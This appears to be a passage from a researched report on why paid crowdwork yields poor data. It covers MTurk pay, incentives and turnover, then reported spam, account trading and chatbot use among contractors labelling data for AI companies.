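Here *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus, and *c*(*q*) is the effort the worker needs to reach quality *q*. Both probabilities are the worker's guesses. Raising *p* improves quality if the worker believes that bad work could lose them the base pay. If the base pay is guaranteed, the first probability is close to 1 whatever the worker does, so raising *p* hardly affects quality.

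In the earlier example of a 50-cent task, careful work paid better only if the requester rejected more than half of the careless answers. If the same task paid $1.50, workers would need to expect only a little more than one in six careless answers to be rejected. Higher pay therefore encourages careful work only if workers expect rejections, and requesters on MTurk rejected so little that experienced workers had reason to stop expecting them.

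The size of the bonus mattered too. In a further proofreading test, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, but across bonuses from zero to $1, the number of mistakes found rose with the bonus, at a rate of 1.4 per dollar. Ho and colleagues use this to explain two earlier disappointing results. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes, but its bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. However, it had no group without a bonus, and it offered 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent, so even its smallest bonus may have been enough to get people's full effort. People in that study did work better on a second task if the bonus had gone up, and worse if it had gone down.

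Two of the fourteen schemes each raised the average number of correct answers by almost half an answer, from 2.08, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One rewarded people for predicting how others would answer, and the other docked their pay when their answers differed from others'. Purely social or psychological appeals had no measurable effect. Both successful schemes suit questions with a right answer better than questions of opinion, where a penalty for disagreement would encourage people to hide unusual views.

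For some tasks, no bonus helped. Ho and colleagues offered $1 to people who transcribed handwriting accurately and saw no clear gain among 220 workers, who already got about 95% of the words right. Among 400 workers who transcribed short recordings of heavily accented speech, accuracy without a bonus was only 75%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the bonus made no difference. People who spent longer on the recordings did no better either, which suggests that their ability limited their accuracy. In proofreading, by contrast, workers who spent more time found more mistakes, on average 0.42 more per extra minute. The team advises requesters to run a small pilot and check whether quality rises with time spent before they pay for a bonus.

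If a task depends on ability, the requester has to find better workers, because her current ones cannot improve by trying harder. These experiments also all predate ChatGPT. A bonus for quality might now reward people for using a chatbot, since the AI-written summaries in the Prolific experiment kept more of the key terms than the human-written ones.

### Publishing what workers and requesters are like

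The most direct test of whether better information helps workers was on oDesk, a freelance site now called Upwork, where employers choose between individual applicants. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly selected workers and gave each either a detailed or a brief public evaluation. The workers she hired found more employment afterwards than those she did not hire, and those with detailed evaluations did better still. Being hired also gives workers experience, so the comparison between detailed and brief evaluations is better evidence that information itself helps them.

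MTurk's inflated approval rates gave requesters much less information about workers. *Boomerang* tested its remedy, which gives workers early access to a requester's later tasks if that requester rates them highly, in an experiment with 35 requesters. Some used an ordinary three-level rating scale, and others used the same scale with the consequences of their ratings explained. Afterwards, all of them privately chose the best worker from each of ten sets of three. The ordinary ratings predicted 3.9 of the ten choices, and the *Boomerang* ratings predicted 4.6. Guessing would predict 3.3, so the ordinary ratings were barely informative and the *Boomerang* ratings were still far from reliable.

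Requesters with a stake in their ratings gave the top rating to an average of 8.7 of 21 workers, compared with 15.2 under the ordinary system. In a parallel experiment, 42 MTurk workers rated requesters, and the number of correct predictions rose from 4.5 to 5.6. Both experiments were short and measured how honestly people rated each other. They did not test whether honest ratings would raise good workers' pay, improve later work or keep people on a platform.

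Workers also lack information about requesters. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, created 36 requester accounts on MTurk and gave twelve of them good reviews on Turkopticon, twelve bad reviews and twelve none. Over three days, the requesters took one-hour turns offering workers 20 cents to identify the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. On the last afternoon, a worker noticed that the reviews looked fake and published a list of the accounts. The main estimates exclude the final twelve hours.

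Compared with requesters who had bad reviews, those with good reviews received work 84% faster and those with no reviews received it 36% faster. The quality was about the same, with between 61% and 63% of the receipts free of errors in all three groups. If careful workers were more likely to consult reviews, requesters with good reviews should have received better work, but they did not. About half of the workers surveyed said they used Turkopticon, so the reviews probably had a larger effect on the workers who saw them.

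A requester whose tasks finish faster could still use the extra time to improve accuracy by giving each receipt to more people. Benson and colleagues found that workers identified drinks correctly 89% of the time. If two people answer and a third settles any disagreement, accuracy rises to 96.6%, assuming errors are independent. This more than doubles the cost per item, but they estimate that a well-reviewed requester could cut the pay per answer enough to offset the increase and still finish sooner than one with no reviews.

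The reviews were also accurate. In a second experiment, one research assistant picked tasks from well-reviewed, badly reviewed and unreviewed requesters, and another did the tasks without knowing which group each came from. The requesters advertised similar pay, but those with bad reviews rejected 7.5% of the work, compared with 1.4% for those with good reviews, and their tasks took longer. Working for well-reviewed requesters therefore paid about 40% more per hour. Workers who could not tell requesters apart faced a lemons problem too.

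### Requesters' power to set pay

Requesters can pay little even when they know exactly how good a worker is, if the worker has few alternatives or cannot easily find them. Economists call this monopsony power, the ability of an employer to cut pay without losing many workers.

Kingsley and colleagues argue that MTurk's design gave requesters this power. In a snapshot from August 2014, 10% of requesters had posted about 98% to 99% of the tasks. Requesters set the price, and workers could only accept or decline it. Amazon showed requesters each worker's approval rate but told workers nothing about a requester's past rejections. Workers used online forums to make up for the missing information. Of 4,856 workers who took a simple test task, nearly half had found it through a forum, and nobody paid them for the time they spent searching. On this account, quality suffers because workers and tasks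 are badly matched, which could also explain why higher pay often fails to improve it.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated how much power requesters had over pay by measuring the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage change in the amount of work people are willing to do when pay rises by 1%. In a highly competitive market the elasticity would be large, because a requester who paid slightly less than her rivals would lose nearly all her workers. On MTurk it was around 0.1, so doubling the pay would attract only about 7% more workers.

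The estimate draws on five earlier MTurk experiments that varied pay at random, some run by members of the same team, and on records of hundreds of thousands of batches of tasks. Dube and colleagues' 2018 working paper gives the details. In one experiment, researchers invited three groups of 600 workers to classify a product review for 3, 4 or 5 cents, and each group could see only its own rate. The task was accepted by 357 workers at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. In another experiment, researchers asked people to think of uses for a brick, and 52% of those offered nothing took part, compared with 69% of those offered 25 cents.

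The departures in Auer and colleagues' study also fit a fairly low elasticity, although they look much more dramatic. Pay for the second survey was sixteen times as high in the highest-paid group as in the lowest-paid group, and the share of people who returned was four times as high, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5. In the two experiments by Dube and colleagues that measured whether workers would continue with a task, the elasticity was mostly between 0.1 and 0.25.

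A simple calculation shows why low elasticities matter. If an hour of work is worth *v* to a requester and the elasticity is ε, the hourly pay that earns her the most is

*w* = *v* · ε / (1 + ε).

With an elasticity of 0.1, this is 9% of what the work is worth, so a requester who valued an hour of work at $9 would offer 82 cents. Dube and colleagues use a fuller model that also counts workers who stay for further tasks, and they put pay below 20% of the work's value. They infer this figure from the elasticity rather than measuring the work's value directly, and it assumes that requesters use all their power over pay.

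Many employers probably do not calculate pay carefully. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* that pay clusters at round numbers, in online labour markets as elsewhere. They attribute this more to employers' imprecision than to workers' preference for round figures. An employer with a lot of power over pay loses little by choosing a round number.

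To explain requesters' power, Kingsley and colleagues stress that a small number of requesters posted most of the tasks. Dube and colleagues think workers had enough requesters to choose from, and suggest instead that workers had different tastes and found tasks hard to compare. Workers could sort tasks by reward, but not by hourly pay.

### Which account the experiments support

Both theories predict low pay, and both can be true at once. In Ipeirotis's model, PanosLabs has power over its best workers' pay because no other employer knows how good they are, so it can underpay them. The high dropout at low pay in Auer and colleagues' study also fits both theories, since even a powerful employer loses some workers when it pays less. Ho and colleagues' results on bonuses don't support either theory over the other, because the workers had already accepted the task and could change only their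 effort.

Hassairi's result favours the lemons theory, which holds only if people who refuse low pay are better workers than those who accept it. The power-over-pay explanation requires only that few people refuse. Auer and colleagues' attention checks are some evidence against the lemons theory, but their low-paid respondents did so well that the checks could hardly have detected better workers.

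The low elasticity is compatible with the lemons theory, because the few workers who leave when pay falls could be mostly good ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 workers are good. With an elasticity of 0.1, halving the pay drives away about seven of the 100. The share of good workers stays at about 10% if those seven are a random sample, but falls to about 3% if all seven are good. An experiment could distinguish these cases by recording the earlier accuracy of everyone who declined an offer.

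Giving requesters better information about workers would test the theories more clearly. If uncertainty about quality holds pay down, requesters who learn that a worker is good should compete for her and raise her pay. If pay is low because workers cannot easily find or compare other work, her pay could stay low even after everyone knows how good she is. Pallais's detailed evaluations helped workers find employment, as the lemons theory predicts, but employers on that site could compete for individual workers. In the period Dube and colleagues studied, MTurk requesters had little ability to pay one worker more than another for the same task.

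The theories also predict different effects from a minimum rate of pay. If requesters hold pay far below the value of the work, they could afford a higher minimum and would still want the work done. If pay is low because most of the work is bad, a higher minimum attracts both good and bad workers, and a requester may lose money on their combined work, as in the earlier example at $6.50 an hour.

None of these experiments followed workers after they turned a task down. Someone who ignored a 5-cent offer may have spent the next hour on a better task from another requester or closed their account.

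## What workers and platform records say about leaving

About half of MTurk's workers left the site each year, according to *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018). The estimate relies on a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017, the researchers posted a 30-second survey that paid one worker 5 cents. Each worker could take part once every 30 days. The survey drew 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers.

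In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of them (21%) had also answered in April. If the April workers made up 21% of everyone available in June, about 13,400 people were available. But this assumes that nobody had left in between, and the overlap shrank as the two samples got further apart. Difallah and colleagues therefore assumed that the share of workers still on the site after *t* days is

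*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

and chose the λ that best fitted the shrinking overlaps. The result was a half-life of 404 days, which means that 47% of workers leave within a year. New workers arrived about as fast as others left. The true pool was also much larger than 13,400, probably at least 100,000, because some workers answered far more often than others.

The formula gives every worker the same chance of leaving, so it cannot show whether good workers left first. Suppose a pool starts with equal numbers of good and bad workers, with a half-life of 300 days for the good ones and 600 for the bad. After 404 days, 51% of the pool remains, close to the 50% expected if everyone had a half-life of 404 days, but good workers now make up less than 40% of those remaining.

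It is also unclear what counted as leaving. A worker in one of Ipeirotis's "golden cages" might ignore 5-cent surveys because a requester who knew her gave her better-paid work, and she would look the same as a worker who had closed her account.

Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped*, found faster turnover in the records of TurkPrime, since renamed CloudResearch. From 2016 to 2018, between 80,000 and 85,000 US workers a year took at least one MTurk study through the company, and more than half of them were new each year. If the pool had stayed the same size and had a half-life of 404 days, fewer than 40% would have been new. But "new" meant new to TurkPrime, so some of these people may have worked on MTurk for years.

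Both estimates count someone who tried one survey the same as someone who did thousands. In TurkPrime's records, 72% of workers had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks, and together they did 12% of the work. The most active 5.7%, fewer than 5,000 people in a typical year, did 42%. If most of that group had left, requesters could have received very different answers with little change in the half-life.

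### Low pay and unpaid time

Low pay gave MTurk workers an obvious reason to leave. In the browser records that Hara and colleagues analysed, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 4% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but a small number of low-paying requesters posted a large share of the tasks. One of them posted more than 400,000 of the roughly 3 million tasks workers completed.

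Workers spent about 45,800 unpaid hours on tasks they accepted and then returned, 4,600 in the gaps between tasks and 240 on tasks that requesters rejected. The figure for rejected tasks covers only the 30% of tasks with a known outcome. If requesters rejected the rest at the same rate, it would be about 700 hours, still a small share of the unpaid time.

The ranking of the first two is less certain than it looks. Workers gave up on the median returned task after 28 seconds, but the mean was more than six minutes, so a few very long cases make up most of the total. Hara and colleagues removed the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks from their data but kept every returned one, including any that a worker had accepted and forgotten. The time between tasks includes only gaps of up to a minute, so it leaves out cases where a worker searched for ten minutes before finding something worth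 doing.

Because workers are paid by the task, careful workers would presumably earn less than careless ones. The browser plug-in did not record answers, so these data cannot show whether they did.

Few of the workers who stayed seem to have had better options. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed about 150 US workers. Of these, 70% said they earned more on MTurk than they would elsewhere, and another 22% said they earned about the same. The lemons theory predicts this, because workers with better alternatives should already have left, but the same would be true of almost any job that people are free to quit, whether or not the better workers had left. The lowest hourly pay respondents said they would accept averaged $13.72, far more than most people in the browser records earned. The survey paid $15 an hour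 and required a 97% approval rate, so it may have reached workers who were unusually good at finding well-paid tasks.

### Rejection of careful work

Workers lost little time to rejected work overall, but they complained about it a great deal. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments on MTurk's participation agreement from 391 US workers, and 437 (40%) concerned rejected work. The share is that high partly because two of the eight discussion topics were about rejection, and those two produced 303 of the 437 comments. On the other six topics, 18% of comments still concerned rejection.

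The workers accepted that requesters should reject work done without reading the instructions, but they objected to losing pay because of a requester's mistake. One had a survey rejected for entering an "old code", although it was the code shown at the end of the survey. Another was told that he had skipped a translation section that did not exist. A third lost two payments because pressing the enter key submitted the task early. The researchers made a similar mistake when a bug broke their task, and 36 workers emailed them within minutes.

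Mistaken rejections take a larger share of a careful worker's gain than of a careless worker's. In the earlier example, a task pays 50 cents and takes 30 cents' worth of effort to do well or 5 cents' worth to do badly. If a faulty form causes the requester to reject one answer in ten, whatever its quality, average pay falls to 45 cents. The careful worker's gain then falls by a quarter, from 20 cents to 15, while the careless worker's falls by a ninth, from 45 cents to 40. The careful worker is now closer to the point where another job would be better.

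Such mistakes also weaken the incentive to take care. If requesters reject a share *d* of careless answers and a share *e* of careful ones, careful work pays better only if

(*d* − *e*)*w* > *c* − *s*,

where, as before, *w* is the payment and *c* and *s* are the costs of careful and careless work. A requester who rejects more of both kinds equally gives nobody a reason to improve.

The damage to a worker's approval rate can last much longer than the loss of pay. A careful worker with 190 approved tasks and no rejections might complete ten more for a requester with a broken form and have them all rejected. Her approval rate would fall from 100% to 95%, and she would need 800 more approvals with no rejections to reach 99%. The spammer in the earlier example, who submitted 30% junk to requesters who seldom rejected it, has a rate of 98.5%. A veteran with 10,000 approved tasks would hardly notice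 ten rejections, so the harm falls mainly on careful workers who are fairly new.

A lower approval rate could exclude workers from many tasks, since 38% of those in Hara and colleagues' data required a minimum rate. These tasks did not pay better by the hour, with a median of $2.30 compared with $2.45 for tasks with no entry requirements. Tasks that required a minimum number of approved tasks paid more, at $4.14. The data group 90% and 99% approval requirements together, so the strictest requesters may have paid better than this comparison suggests. Even if they did not, workers below the cut-off had fewer tasks to choose from and had to search more.

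McInnis and colleagues report that many workers responded to the risk of rejection by avoiding requesters who were new or had no reviews, and by preferring short tasks with clear standards to long or open-ended ones. If careful workers did this more than careless ones, a first-time requester with a long writing task would have drawn from a worse pool of workers even if nobody had left MTurk. However, in their experiment with invented reviews, Benson and colleagues found no sign that well-reviewed requesters received better work, at least on a short task with clear answers.

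### How quality checks look to workers

Some rules that requesters use to catch careless workers also penalise experienced ones. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22% of workers said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. Hata and colleagues found that practised workers took 25% less time to check a label than they had at first, with no loss of accuracy. A minimum time based on how long newcomers take would catch some of these experienced workers. Minimum times are also easy to get around, since 42% of the workers surveyed said they did something else until enough time had passed.

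One worker described putting a lot of effort into a task but being unable to submit it because they had exceeded the maximum time.

Fifty-six percent of respondents called the Masters requirement unreasonable, mainly because Amazon had reportedly stopped awarding the status in 2019, so people who joined later could not qualify however good their work was. Respondents were more tolerant of approval-rate filters, and the median worker thought 98% was a reasonable minimum. About 40% said that a requester's record of approving work affected how hard they tried, and 36% said it affected whether they started the task.

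Some comments also cast doubt on whether higher pay attracts better workers. According to one respondent, very high pay makes people rush to do as many tasks as possible before others take them all. The lemons theory assumes that good workers can get the job if they want it. On MTurk, where tasks went to whoever accepted them first, well-paid tasks could run out before careful workers had done many.

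These views come from workers who chose to answer a survey about their working conditions, and Huang and colleagues discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. The survey can show that workers resent a rule, but not that they leave because of it.

Other research has asked workers whether they want to quit. Hara and colleagues link poor conditions, low quality and high turnover, citing a 2016 paper by Brawley and Pury on job satisfaction and turnover among MTurk workers and two other works. For *Active Community Participation and Crowdworking Turnover* (2018), Ma, Khansa and Kim surveyed workers twice and found that those who were active in online communities such as TurkerNation had less desire to quit, and that this effect lasted. Workers in these communities warn one another about bad requesters and share well-paid tasks, which may make the work more bearable. But people who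 already plan to stay may also be more willing to spend time on forums, and many who say they want to quit never do.

### Whether better workers leave sooner

Most of the studies above recorded either work quality or departures, but not both, so they cannot test the prediction that better workers leave sooner. The clearest exception is an experiment by Hata and colleagues, in which better workers stayed longer.

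The researchers asked 1,134 MTurk workers to check whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Each task contained 58 yes-or-no questions, including three gold questions, and a worker's rating was the share of their last 30 gold questions they answered correctly. The researchers randomly set the pass mark at 96% or 70%. Half of the workers could see their rating and the pass mark, while the others learned only whether each task had been accepted. A worker whose rating was below the pass mark could still be paid for a task by getting all three of its gold questions right.

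Of the 267 workers shown a 96% pass mark, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. Almost all of those shown a 70% pass mark continued after falling below it, and many recovered to more than 96%. Workers did not adjust their accuracy to the pass mark. Group averages ranged from 93.3% to 95.2%, and the differences were too small to rule out chance.

When workers could see a strict standard, those who missed it left. The standard also removed some good workers, because the 96% mark allowed only one mistake in 30. If mistakes are independent, a worker who gets 95.5% of gold questions right, the median in a pilot study, would be below the mark about 39% of the time, and one who gets 99% right would be below it about 4% of the time. Most ordinary workers who kept going would eventually fall below it.

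The experiment suggests that measuring quality can make the weaker workers leave first. It does not refute the lemons theory, because the requester measured quality constantly and acted on it, which few requesters on MTurk did. The experiment also covers only workers leaving a single task, and the 200 workers may have moved straight on to another requester.

Two studies of other kinds of platform had similar findings. *Dropout Prediction in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Bhattacharyya, 2016) examined 13,114 contests on Flightfox, a site where people competed for a fee by finding the best travel itinerary. Of the 724 workers who dropped out, 366 had won less than 10% of their contests. But the paper does not report how many workers with such low success rates stayed. If half of all workers on the site rarely won, about half of the dropouts would also have rarely won, even if success had no effect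 on leaving.

*Turnover in the Gig Economy* (Schned, Gussek and Wiesche, 2024) analysed 29,437 online freelancers and found that the more successful ones were less likely to leave. Freelancers were also more likely to leave when average pay in the offline labour market was higher, as the lemons theory assumes. These findings may not apply to MTurk. Clients on a freelance platform can usually see a person's reputation before hiring them, and success brings more work, whereas a careful MTurk worker got much less benefit from a good record.

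### Why experienced workers may give better answers

In the political scientists' 2020 audit, the most experienced workers gave fewer suspect answers. This seems to conflict with the idea that good workers leave, but experienced workers could do better because they have learned the job, because careless workers have quit or been excluded, or because people who joined in earlier years were better to begin with.

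Learning seems to explain little in labelling tasks, since the workers Hata and colleagues followed hardly changed in accuracy. Practice matters more in surveys, but its effect is not always useful. Robinson and colleagues gave workers a well-known three-question reasoning test. Those who met the usual recruitment requirements of at least 100 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate averaged 2.0 correct answers, compared with 1.3 for workers with fewer than 50 tasks. But 75% of the first group had seen the test before, compared with 28% of the newcomers.

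The newcomers did about as well on most other measures. Among them, 79% passed all four attention checks, compared with 81% of the workers recruited under the usual rules. They contradicted themselves slightly less often and spent about 18 minutes on the survey, compared with 13 for the other workers. TurkPrime had a commercial interest in showing that MTurk still held plenty of good, unused participants, but the researchers published their data. The good results did not last. Shimoni and Axelrod found that the quality of MTurk data was relatively low by 2024.

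Comparing veterans with newcomers can mislead when the quality of new arrivals changes. Suppose 90% of the workers who joined in 2016 were careful, and by 2020 half of the careful ones and a quarter of the careless ones had left. Careful workers would still make up 86% of those remaining. If only 70% of the workers who joined in 2020 were careful, the veterans would look better than the newcomers, even though careful veterans had left at twice the rate of careless ones.

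Following people who joined at the same time would avoid this problem, and a few early answers may be enough to measure their quality. Hata and colleagues predicted workers' later accuracy from their first five tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, about half the error of assuming everyone was average. But they tested the method only on people who had completed at least 200 tasks, which excludes everyone who left early. Comparing the first five tasks of people who soon quit with those of people who stayed would show which group did better work.

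The same test might be harder on the platforms that have replaced MTurk. Prolific has a waiting list, and *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) reports that Prolific workers rarely turn down tasks they are eligible for, so there may be few voluntary departures to study. Companies that recruit and vet people to train AI models can also stop offering someone work. The lemons theory is only about workers who leave for better jobs, but a worker may also disappear from such a company's records because her project ended or the company judged her answers poor.

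## Reports from companies that label data for AI

Companies that recruit people to train AI models presumably know who submitted each answer, how long it took and whether a reviewer accepted it. Outside researchers can't see those records or the data the companies deliver, so they can't audit the work as they audited MTurk. The public evidence is mostly leaked documents, company statements and accounts from workers willing to talk. Many workers can't talk freely, because non-disclosure agreements are common in the industry, according to AFP (2025). One worker it interviewed could not name the employer that she said owed her about $900. This evidence can show that something went wrong and how, but it rarely includes the total number of submissions, which is needed to calculate how often it happens.

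### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The best-documented failure occurred at Scale AI. From March 2023 to April 2024, Scale ran a project called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems. The contributors, who were meant to be experts in their fields, worked through Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms Scale owned. Blum used internal documents to describe the project in *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*, published in the business magazine Inc. in June 2025.

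Landymore, summarising Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, reports that the documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". This description is broader than a low-quality response in the narrow sense, because a qualified chemist who tries hard can also write incorrect information.

A former Remotasks manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether workers had them. There were also too few people to track down spammers. The manager said the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. So much of the text came from chatbots that Scale advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI writing. A Scale spokesperson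 told Inc. (2024) that the response to another Remotasks project, Bulba Ice, had overwhelmed the company.

Former contractors said that Scale often paid spammers because it could not catch them all, and that some it caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location. One said that people "made so much money". A project that offers work meant for experts without checking for expertise is much like RotisLabs in Ipeirotis's model, where raising the pay attracts weak workers along with strong ones.

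Scale's spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. This does not necessarily contradict the former workers, who were describing submissions before Scale filtered them. Suppose 30% of submissions were spam. If reviewers removed 90% of the spam and no good work, spam would make up about 4% of what Google received. If they removed only half the spam, it would make up nearly 18%. Neither the workers' accounts nor Scale's reply includes the figures needed to tell how much spam reached Google. A passage from the Inc. article, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), leaves open whether unqualified workers had lowered the quality of Google's data. Even if they had, Google might have filtered the data again before using it. But even if Scale's safeguards worked well, spammers who still got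 paid had no reason to stop.

People who use the data are better placed to judge it. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in June 2025. At the end of August, *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025, TechCrunch) reported that, according to several sources, researchers in Meta's TBD Labs considered Scale's data low-quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. The complaint is second-hand and includes no measurements, but Meta's investment makes it more credible, because it gave Meta a reason to want Scale's data to be good. The complaint may also have had little to do with spam, since a conscientious worker with no medical training can still write a poor answer to a medical question. According to the article, Scale built its business on a large, cheap workforce doing simple labelling, while training newer models requires doctors, lawyers and scientists.

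### Country bans and the trade in accounts

Scale also tried to control spam by excluding whole countries. The memos and guidelines that Inc. obtained called for refusing or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes careful workers along with spammers. It may even make the remaining mix of workers worse, since the people most likely to return are those willing to lie about where they live.

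Kenyan workers say that Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 without paying them what it owed. Its parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. An outsider can't tell whether the closures removed cheats or experienced workers.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier and similar platforms, which some Kenyan workers have used to regain access. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one registered in Kenya. Some account holders sell the account outright, while others keep it in their own name, let someone abroad do the work and split the pay. The worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a commercial VPN.

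The reporters posed as a Spaniard called Bartolome and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He claimed to set up ten false accounts a day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo ID. They also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller took $70 and then another $30, demanded $50 more, and never handed over the password.

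In a second test, they posed as a Romanian account holder offering 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya showed interest. One sent images with dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy he used. Another said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. A third, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the company evidently caught some of the account sharing.

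The reporters never got the account they paid for, so the $70 asking price may reflect fraud against buyers more than the cost of getting back in after a ban. If a working account did cost $70, a ban would be a weak threat, because a spammer earning $35 an hour could buy a new one with two hours' pay. Fraud also makes the size of the trade hard to estimate. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to accounts, some real and some fake. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the outlet alerted it. The number of groups doesn't show how many accounts changed hands or how much work anyone did through them.

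Work done through a borrowed account may be good. The man with the Canadian account said he avoided suspension by submitting high-quality work, though he was asking for a job when he said it. The reporters did not test anyone's answers. The harm is clearer when a client wants native speakers of Italian, or when a company assigns difficult tasks based on an account's record, which may describe several people or someone who did none of the work.

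Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier's workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Workers must also submit identity documents and a video of their face, and the company repeats these checks without explanation, according to the complaints. Regulators have not yet ruled. If the allegations are accurate, Scale has the kind of keystroke data that Asher and colleagues used to detect outside text on Prolific, and its platform has more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale could probably estimate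 far better than any academic team how much of its workers' writing comes from chatbots.

### Contractors who used AI to train AI

An identity check cannot stop a verified worker from submitting a chatbot's work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on projects for OpenAI and obtained internal documents. Some of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the replies. Two of the three said people had been fired for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

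Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. It gave no figures. The number of dismissals alone wouldn't show how common the practice is, because it also depends on how many offenders the company catches. For example, if Mercor dismissed 2% of its contractors for using AI, the true share of offenders would be 8% if it caught a quarter of them and 40% if it caught one in twenty.

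The documents forbid reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable, whereas Scale had recommended one to its supervisors during the Bulba project. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern, not a single clue. Academic researchers told Velutharambath and colleagues that they relied on much the same signs. Nobody outside the companies knows how often these signs lead to a correct decision. Contractors also post examples in chat channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but the answers are only other contractors' opinions.

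Reviewers must also keep their reasons from workers, so that workers do not learn what to hide. This makes cheating harder, but it also hurts honest workers, as mistaken rejections on MTurk do, because those who happen to write like a chatbot cannot find out what to change.

AI judgments can be useful for training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, developers use a language model instead of people to rank answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that early studies found this worked about as well as human feedback on benchmarks and was much cheaper. But developers can get a chatbot's judgments directly. When a contractor secretly supplies them, the developer pays a human's price and wrongly treats the judgments as independent of the AI.

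A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose answers at random, and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training. Sabotage does more damage than random choice when several people compare the same two answers. If nine in ten always pick the better answer and the tenth chooses at random, the better answer wins on average by 95% to 5%. If the tenth always picks the worse one, the better answer wins by 90% to 10%, so the margin shrinks by twice as much. Lack of effort and lack of skill are also poor explanations for sabotage, because finding the worst answer requires reading them all, and a person who can find it could have done the job well. One anonymous account cannot show how common such behavior is, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

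### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their labellers

In preference data, a worker who honestly disagrees with others can look like one who is deliberately giving bad answers. Coyne compares the opposite approaches to this problem that two AI developers published in 2022.

OpenAI's researchers (Ouyang and colleagues) screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers. They used a "soft" cut-off of 75% agreement, compared applicants' rankings of answers with their own, and scored applicants' replies to sensitive prompts. They wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences". On this view, labellers stand in for researchers who do not have time to judge every answer, so a careful applicant with different values is as unsuitable as a careless one.

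Anthropic's researchers (Bai and colleagues) chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few whose data was very poor, but did not otherwise filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and hoped that a large, diverse set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set checked more thoroughly.

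A test of whether applicants agree with the researchers can keep out nearly all random clickers, but also many careful people. Suppose applicants compare 20 pairs of answers and must agree with the researchers on at least 15. Someone who clicks at random passes only about 2% of the time. A careful person who would agree with the researchers on 70% of all such pairs fails about 58% of the time, and one who would agree on 80% fails about 20% of the time. Anthropic's approach kept careful workers who disagreed with the researchers, but probably also some careless ones whose data was not bad enough to attract attention.

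Both papers describe work from before ChatGPT's release, and neither shows what the companies do now. Coyne (2026) found that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. In their public statements, Scale, Outlier and Mercor likewise describe safeguards and rules but don't say how many answers or workers they exclude.

Publishing how often labellers agree would not fill this gap, because low agreement could come from unclear instructions as well as careless work. OpenAI's 2022 instructions, for example, asked labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a labeller could reasonably read this as asking for their own opinion, the company's or the public's.

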